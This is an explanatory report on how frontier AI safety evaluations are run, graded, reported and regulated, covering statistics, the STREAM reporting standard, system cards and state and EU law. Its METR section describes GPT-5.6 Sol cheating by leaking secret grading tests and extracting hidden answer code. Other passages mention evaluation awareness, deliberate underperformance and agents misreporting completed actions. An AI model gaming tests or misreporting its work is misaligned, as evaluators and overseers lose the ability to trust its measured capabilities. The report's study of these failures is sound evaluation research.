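The amount of elicitation needed depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. A criminal gang has fewer resources for it than a foreign intelligence service. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' safety policies, quotes one company's promise to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers gave this part of the policy 75%. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it used to retrain the model. Someone who sees only an evaluation score can't check such details, as OpenAI's outside reviewers could for gpt-oss.

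### Repeated attempts and error bars

Suppose the developer gave its model one attempt at each of the 100 break-in tasks. If the tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection, the standard error of the score is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%. That is the usual error bar, and it allows for luck both in the choice of tasks and in the model's performance on the day.

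An attacker can try more than once. If the model has probability pᵢ of solving task i on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Testers call the average of this over all the tasks pass@k. It depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks, about which a score from one attempt gives no information. Here are three models that would each be expected to score 20%:

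| Success rate on each attempt | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten | Standard error after ten attempts at each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on all 100 tasks | 20% | 89% | almost 0% | 1.3 points |
| 50% on 40 tasks, 0% on 60 | 20% | 40% | 0.04% | 2.6 points |
| 100% on 20 tasks, 0% on 80 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 points |

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the first model is by far the most dangerous, because it solves nearly everything when given ten tries. A business that wanted a reliable assistant would prefer the third. Anthropic's guide to testing agents recommends pass@k when a single success is enough, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, when users need consistency.

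The last column shows how much a developer gains by running each task ten times and averaging the results. The standard error is then given by

SE² = (V + W/k) / n

where n is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts at each, V is the variance of the success rates from one task to another, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much results on the same task vary between attempts. More attempts shrink only the second term. For the third model that term is already zero, and the error bar would narrow only if the testers wrote more tasks. A developer that treated its 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate tasks would report an error of 1.3 points for all three models, which for the third is about a third of the true figure.

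All this assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. If the test computer runs short of memory, many attempts fail together. Anthropic also found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the record of changes that earlier attempts left behind. The remedy is to start every attempt from a clean environment.

A model's success rate also depends on whether it is told that an answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers within one run. Some runs told the model whether each answer was correct, while others told it only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback on correctness and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether it has worked, so a cyber test without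 feedback may understate the danger. Immediate feedback is less realistic in a test of chemical synthesis, because a person following a model's instructions may not find out for days whether they worked.

In these experiments a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

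### Grading

Testers can have a program, another model or a person grade the results. Programs are cheap and consistent, but they can reject correct answers that their programmers did not foresee. On CORE-Bench, the grading program marked an answer of 96.12 wrong because the answer on file was 96.124991…. Kapoor's team reviewed the failures by hand, accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks, and dropped a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now lists the benchmark as solved.

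The grading errors were there from the start, but they were hard to notice when the best systems scored about 20%. Stronger models solved tasks in legitimate ways that the designers had not expected, and the grading program marked those solutions wrong. Such errors lower scores most for the most capable models, which are the ones safety testers worry about.

Some errors reward the wrong behaviour. METR found that the instructions for several of its tasks set a score for the model to reach, but the grading program required a higher one. A model that stopped at the target as instructed therefore failed, while one that ignored the target and kept going could pass.

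When testers use a model as a grader, Anthropic advises them to check its grades against those of human experts and to let it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Testers also have to choose whether to grade the record of what a model did or the result. The two can differ. For example, an AI booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

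### How METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, METR ran into a grading problem that it could not solve by fixing the grader. It was estimating the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so a model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance on tasks that take a person two hours.

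GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

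METR then had three ways to treat the attempts in which it had caught the model cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and attempts are the same. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

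METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest was well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR also said that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator using slightly different instructions might have seen less cheating and had no reason to mention it.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion may well be right, but the test METR set out to run contributed little to it. Anyone who saw only "11.3 hours" next to the conclusion would naturally assume that the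 conclusion was based on that figure.

The cheating was also evidence of how the model tends to behave. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open enough for OpenAI and METR to catch, because this suggested that they would also notice worse tendencies. A future model that seemed to cheat much less could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Comparison with people

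A score of 20% means little to most readers until they know how well people do on the same tasks. The developer in the example could give its 100 tasks to security professionals, or it could recruit novices, let half of them use the model, and see whether they got further than the rest. The second design better addresses the question about criminals with modest skills, but it is slower and costs more.

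The choice of people to compare a model against matters as much as the choice of tasks. OpenAI's indicative threshold for its troubleshooting test was the 80th percentile of only 12 experts. In a group that small, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of about two people near the top, and 12 different experts could easily have set it several points higher or lower.

The statistical analysis can then determine what the comparison appears to show. Chan's example is an older OpenAI study that tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. The researchers scored experts and students on five parts of the task: thinking of a threat, obtaining the materials, growing the agent, preparing it and releasing it. With GPT-4, the experts did better on all five parts and the students on three.

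OpenAI treated the five parts as five separate tests. Statisticians normally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, and with five independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by five and require each result to be significant at the 1% level. None of OpenAI's results met that threshold, so it reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that the five parts belong to one task, so OpenAI should have added the scores and tested the total. By his account, the total shows that GPT-4 helped people who already had some expertise.

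Chan's analysis fits the question better, because an attacker has to get through every part. But he proposed it after the results were known, when it is easy to find an analysis that gives a clearer answer. If OpenAI had published its analysis plan before the study began, readers could have seen that nobody had picked the method to suit the result. In any case, a small study that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that there is none.

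### From a score to a decision

Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 25% of the break-in tasks. Its model scored 20%, which is below the threshold, but the confidence interval reaches 28%, and a cautious rule would use the upper end. With ten attempts at each task, the model might solve anywhere from 20% to 89% of them. The developer could decide for or against the extra safeguards from the same data unless its rule specifies the number of attempts and how to account for error.

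In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic bases its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it has considered enough kinds of threat. Test scores support some of these claims, but no score could show whether someone has thought of every threat. The report also lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes.

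The rules that determine what a score means for a release also change. Three new versions of Anthropic's safety policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so a reader has to find out which version applied at the time.

Evaluators can agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether it has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

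Test results are also harder to interpret if the developer used the same tests during training. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem about the system card for Claude 4, which says that Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide further training. Nostalgebraist infers that Anthropic kept training until the model did well on enough of the tests and then released that checkpoint, though the card does not say so. If that is what happened, the released model was bound to pass, and its results don't show whether it learned the behaviour the tests were meant to measure or only how to pass them. To find out, the developer would need tests that had played no part in training.

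A model can also distort a propensity test by treating the situation as a test and behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis found signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Anthropic's advice on building safety tests

In November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, based on its own experience. It says a safety evaluation should establish whether the model did the right thing with a given input, and how severe the harm would be if it did not. The inputs should include benign requests as well as malicious ones, because a wrong answer to a well-meant question about the right dose of a drug could cause serious harm.

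The company uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, but it admits that good ones are hard to build and that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. It also accepts that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

Its guide to testing agents goes into more detail about the work, and much of the advice responds to faults like those described above:

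- **Design.** Two experts should independently agree on whether an answer passes. Testers should write a solution of their own to prove that each task is possible, and include cases in which the model should hold back as well as cases in which it should act. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it used some questions that needed a search and others that the model could answer from memory, because a test with only the first kind would have rewarded searching for everything.
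- **Running.** The scaffold in the test should work much like the one in the product. If a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable.
- **Interpretation.** Testers should read transcripts regularly, since these show whether the model made a real mistake or the grader rejected a good answer. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the test and read some of the transcripts.

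Readers outside the company usually see only the score and have to trust that somebody did this checking. Sometimes the published number is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May of that year, gave incorrect results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic published the right figures on 5 August, in a supplement about a later model, and corrected the original card on 2 September.

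## What developers publish today, and what the law requires

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a developer's safety tests from its system cards. These documents have grown quickly. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, had six pages, while Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, had 319. But the most detailed cards of 2025 still left out much of what a reader would need to repeat the tests, and no law in California, New York or the European Union requires developers to publish that information.

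### System cards in 2025 and 2026

System cards began as a voluntary practice, and developers did not always keep to it. Google and OpenAI were among the companies that had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some people argued that the promise did not require a report on the day of release. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called Google's eventual six-page report "meager" and "worrisome". Google published a fuller version in June.

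Practice varied even more across the industry. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about tests of their main models. On chemical and biological risks, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations over 16 pages of its card for Claude Opus 4, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published none for its R1 model.

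Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* explains that Google now publishes two kinds of document. A model card gives a short overview, and for some models a separate safety report gives the full results. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists sixteen entries in the Gemini family dated 2026, including minor releases such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, so Google has closed much of the gap in length. Anthropic's cards have also become somewhat shorter. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review, gives the length of the June card as 319 pages, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* gives the length of the September card as over 200.

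OpenAI also wrote for two kinds of reader when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, publishing a full system card and a much shorter *Safety overview* (2026) that lists the points it considered most important. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and capabilities that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and describes the method and results for each.

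Developers also revise their cards after publication. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic corrected the effort level listed for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, from "max" to "high". In September, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix, almost three weeks after release. Both companies recorded the changes in a log. Anyone who quotes a score from one of these cards should therefore give the version's date.

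### What a good report should contain

A long card can still leave out the most important details. To make such omissions easier to see, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what developers should report about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The researchers, from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI (a research centre on AI governance), consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and drew partly on reporting standards in clinical medicine. The first version of STREAM applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't cover studies of how much AI helps people with a task, or exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

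STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the report should tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test concerns, which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and one example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who or what graded the answers, and how the developer checked the grading |
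| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used to draw out its ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was no such group |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

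Some of the 28 are alternatives. For example, a report has to describe its human graders only if people did the grading.

McCaslin and colleagues give a report half a point on a criterion if it meets a minimum, a full point if it also meets further requirements, and nothing otherwise. On the criterion for example questions, a developer gets half a point for printing one question with a sample answer. For the full point, it must also state whether the question is typical of the test in difficulty and in relevance to the threat. A developer that used only part of a longer test must explain how it chose the questions, since picking the hardest ones would make the model look weaker than it is.

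The criterion that does the most to connect a test to a decision covers which scores would count as evidence. At a minimum, the developer must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, explain why it chose them, and state whether it did so before or after running the test.

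McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer to show how this could look. In it, an imaginary developer registers in advance, with an outside body, that it will treat a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test as strong evidence that an AI model lacks expert-level ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. The threshold is based on the scores of students with some scientific training. A multiple-choice test is much easier than helping with real experiments, so a model that does worse than these students almost certainly can't do the harder job. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to further tests. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that a weapon-maker probably wouldn't need.

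That answer takes one paragraph and a two-line table, which supports the designers' view that the standard need not burden developers much. They designed it so that a company running careful tests would only have to write down what it had already done. They also tried to make the questions specific, because almost any answer would satisfy a vague one such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" Before finishing the standard, they had five people use it to grade two recent model reports, and clarified the wording where the scores showed a need.

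Developers don't lose credit for leaving out details that would be dangerous to publish, provided they confirm in the card that they gave those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body provides a statement about them. A milder option is to redact only part of a question. In the sample question, the pathogen and the steps of the answer are blacked out, but the question's structure, the approximate length of the missing text and the question's place in the range of difficulty are still visible, so a reader can tell how demanding the task is without learning how to do it.

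STREAM grades only how developers report their tests. A badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. A card also gets no credit for information published elsewhere, such as human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. Readers of a 300-page card are unlikely to look up the original paper for every score, though the rule may seem harsh to developers who use well-documented public tests.

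A report that fully meets the STREAM standard may not let an outsider repeat a test, because, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, some results depend on private tests, private scaffolds or unreleased versions of a model. The standard asks for level 3 disclosure, which is a description of the method, and a single test item from level 4.

### How three system cards scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's June report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and all three then met to settle differences. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The table shows some of their findings. The Virology Capabilities Test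 (VCT) tests how well models troubleshoot virology experiments.

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met at least partly for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | 11 of 23 at most | 5 of 19 at most |
| Example question | No | No | No |
| Full account of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Human scores on VCT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on VCT | No | No | Yes |
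| Specific results that would have changed the overall conclusion | No | No | No |

The totals differ because not every criterion applies to every test. They also include partial credit, which makes the reports look more complete than they were.

Each report included something useful that another lacked. Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each criterion from the three reports and found 16 of 23 criteria met at least partly, including eight met in full. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. Some of the missing details were simple, such as the number of questions, which a developer could look up in the benchmark's original paper.

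All three reports omitted the same seven criteria, including an example question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld examples because of security or contamination, and elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. Those reasons don't explain why developers didn't say what would have changed their conclusion. Developers may find this hard to say because they weigh the evidence as a whole and don't know in advance how they would combine it.

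OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test. Neither explained how scores on several tests would combine into a higher or lower risk rating. Reed and colleagues wanted developers to publish, in advance, a set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. They did not ask for a binding formula, and accepted that developers might revise the set later. OpenAI's gpt-oss card, from August 2025, gave an indicative threshold for one test but none for the overall decision.

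Three examples show how much a missing detail can matter.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests. The new model did somewhat better on each, but that doesn't show whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. Adding the human scores changes how alarming the chart looks, although one comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder form of VCT than the model did.

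OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the VCT. It had asked the models to pick the one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which a model must find all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first format had probably become too easy to separate them. OpenAI did name the format it had used, and it couldn't have followed a recommendation that SecureBio had not yet published. But few readers would have guessed from the name that the format could hide a difference this large between the models.

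Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about specific steps towards making a biological weapon. It did not explain whether the questions required facts, plans or reasoning, or how detailed an answer had to be. Readers could calculate from the number of questions that a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Publishing one partly redacted question would have shown them much more about the test, with little risk of contaminating it.

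Reed and colleagues chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so typical practice in early 2025 was probably worse. However, all three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they thought that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. The Future of Life Institute may disagree with one of them, since it credits Google with human baselines for its chemical and biological tests, while Reed and colleagues found that Google's report did not compare Gemini with human experts.

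### The newer cards on the same points

Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, and the cards of 2026 bear this out in part.

**Tasks.** Anthropic's September card names the cyber tests it used, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Readers who know these benchmarks can tell roughly what work they involve, but they can't be sure of a test's format from its name alone. VCT, for example, has two versions with different formats.

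**Elicitation.** Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has a general section on elicitation, about a page long, and short sections on elicitation for cyberattack and manipulation. Another section covers whether the model recognised biological and chemical tests and deliberately did badly on them. These are the right subjects, but a page or two is too short to give the prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets for every test in a report of more than 90 pages.

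The summary of cyber results in Anthropic's September card compares Claude Mythos 5.1 with the company's earlier models. Mythos 5.1 beats Claude Opus 5 on almost every test. Google made the same kind of comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It shows improvement, but not how the model compares with a skilled attacker. In biology, human scores are a less useful comparison than they used to be. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models have overtaken the experts on most of the published multiple-choice tests. A test on which models outscore experts can no longer rule out danger.

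OpenAI explains in its overview that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability because, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Readers can understand this decision rule, but it describes an ability rather than a score, so they still have to rely on OpenAI's judgment about which results show that a model has reached the threshold. Google also relies partly on its own judgment when it decides which threats matter. In the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, it explains that it also uses published research, case studies and expert surveys, and concedes that its estimates of the possible harm are highly uncertain.

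xAI's card raises a problem that the earlier reports did not have. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, so a reader needs to know which arrangement produced each score. STREAM already asks for the exact version of the model and the methods of elicitation, and a developer could report the arrangement there.

### Broader measures of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is broader than STREAM, which looks closely at one kind of test. The index scores companies on 100 items, worth one point each, about how they build, test and distribute their models. The items on evaluation include separate ones for whether a developer reports tests of its model's capabilities and risks and whether outsiders could reproduce those tests. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year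 before, though the items had also changed.

The index is stricter about secrecy than STREAM. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no point for an item on new training data written by people, although the company said it kept this information private for safety and security reasons. A company can get the point on payments for licensed data without disclosing the terms if it explains that its contracts forbid disclosure, but Google said only that it did not disclose them. Under STREAM, a developer with a security reason for withholding details can get full credit by showing them to an independent body.

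*Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper by Staufer and colleagues, proposes that every evaluation report describe the circumstances of the evaluation, such as who carried it out and whether anyone reviewed the work. Most of the reports they examined left out important information of this kind, including the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. These disclosures can be short. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR disclosed its access and Anthropic's right of veto in a few sentences.

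### Legal duties in California, New York and Europe

The law now requires developers to disclose some information about their tests, but most of the detail goes to officials or stays with the company.

| | What developers must publish | What officials can receive |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results for each new frontier model | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of assessments of risk from the company's internal use of its models |
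| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | A safety framework and information about new models, much as in California | Reports of serious incidents |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model report, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | Technical documentation, including how the developer tested the model and the results, and the full model report |

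California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they use outside evaluators, and how they take the results into account before release.

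When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer can publish all this in its system card.

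A summary of an assessment and its results corresponds to levels 1 and 2. The law doesn't require developers to publish test questions, prompts, computing budgets or grading instructions, so a developer could comply with a card much less detailed than those Reed and colleagues graded. The developer may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

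Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The threat of a penalty gives a published conclusion more weight than a press release, though readers still can't check it themselves.

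*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. Lawmakers hoped the evidence would help them write better policies later. The writers note that California still has to decide how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and they think it needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models.

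New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to the Carnegie report.

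The EU's AI Act requires developers to give more detail about their methods, but mostly to officials. A company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation of how it tested the model and what it found, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. For models that may pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the documentation must describe the evaluation strategy in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and how the developer identified the model's limitations. Developers of these models must also test them using standardised, up-to-date methods. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

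The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report covers the tasks in each evaluation, how the developer ran and graded it, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials therefore receive a full level 3 description and some level 4 material, including several details that Reed and colleagues could not find in the public cards.

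The public gets less information, because signatories publish only a summary of the model report, and only when and to the extent that this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the summary need only describe the results at a high level.

### The missing duty to make tests repeatable

California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained almost the same words, but the amended law follows SB 53, which has no such clause.

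Both clauses would have required developers to record and retain the details of their tests, but not to publish them in every system card, and outsiders would still have needed permission to see them. Dropping the clause was a loss even for officials, because if a developer doesn't record its prompts, tools and computing budget at the time, nobody, including the developer, can properly reconstruct the test after an accident.

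The EU Code, which is voluntary, comes closest to filling this gap. It requires signatories to run evaluations rigorously enough to be reproducible. A developer can choose to show this by securely giving the AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation, or by having the evaluations independently reproduced or peer reviewed. None of the three systems requires a developer to publish enough for any reader to repeat a test.

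### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch testing as it happens. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

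## Three answers to whether developers should publish their methods

No law requires developers to publish enough for a reader to repeat their tests. Some researchers and officials want everyone who tests AI systems to publish as much of their methods and evidence as they safely can. Developers have mostly preferred to publish their findings and choose how much to reveal about their methods. In 2026 several of them also backed a compromise in which trusted outsiders examine the methods in private and publish their conclusions.

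People can hold more than one of these views. Ajeya Cotra, who argues for openness, works at METR, an organisation that developers trust with confidential information. Anthropic has let METR's staff into its offices and still keeps some of its methods private. The disagreement is mostly about what evaluators should do by default and who decides on the exceptions.

### Publish as much as possible

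In her essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues for openness about one kind of danger, that people will lose control of AI systems. She was giving her own views, not METR's. She wrote mainly about investigations by outside evaluators, though she thinks developers should publish much more evidence about this danger themselves.

Cotra thinks it is premature to focus on getting outsiders to verify developers' safety claims, as much of the discussion did that month, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Developers report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. She expects the industry will need common safety standards, and writing good ones requires knowing what each company does now and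 how well it works. She thinks the most urgent need is more and better evidence, and that whoever gathers it should publish as much as possible.

The first of her three arguments is that publication lets companies learn from each other. If one company finds a good way to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour, a rival can adopt the method only if it knows enough to rebuild it on its own systems and see whether it works there. Companies mostly learn about each other's work from what is public, because it is socially and legally hard to share such details with competitors in private. Cotra says that people have tried private exchanges between companies and found them very difficult. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn from them, but these documents rarely give enough detail to be as useful as they could be.

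Cotra's second argument is that outside scientists should help solve that problem too, although companies could in theory solve it among themselves. At present, outside scientists know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much to a discussion of standards. They would bring fresh ideas and different incentives. A university scientist would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but has much less to gain from faster progress than a company's employees do. She expects standards written with outside scientists' help to strike a very different balance between safety and speed.

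Finally, publication allows people to judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and reports only that the risk is low, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was good. If evaluators normally explain their evidence and how they analysed it, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they would no longer have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

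Even METR has not fully met this standard. In August 2026 it published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra admits that the report, despite its appendix on methodology, left out the prompts and the code. She says that limited capacity and the need to negotiate redactions keep any such report from being perfectly transparent. She also thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That may be true of the evidence METR published, but a reader who suspected that the wording of the prompts had affected the results could not check.

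Two months earlier, Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) discussed a much more radical kind of openness, in response to a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together. Under the plan, everyone can see almost anything that an AI company's researchers can see, including training code, and can run the same experiments. Only model weights, customer data and a little other sensitive information stay protected. This goes well beyond level 5 in the scheme used here, since it covers how developers build models as well as how they test them. Cotra likes the idea because scientists would not have to say in advance which information will matter, and researchers at rival companies could point out when somebody was breaking the spirit of a rule. She admits that it would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and much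 of the United States' lead over China, and she expects the world to end up with something more limited.

ISED, the Canadian ministry, makes a more moderate case for openness that covers every kind of evaluation. Its default is maximum transparency, and it sets a minimum that every evaluator should publish:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to inform
- what the evaluator measured and how
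- the version of the model and its settings
- the uncertainty in the results and the limits on what they mean
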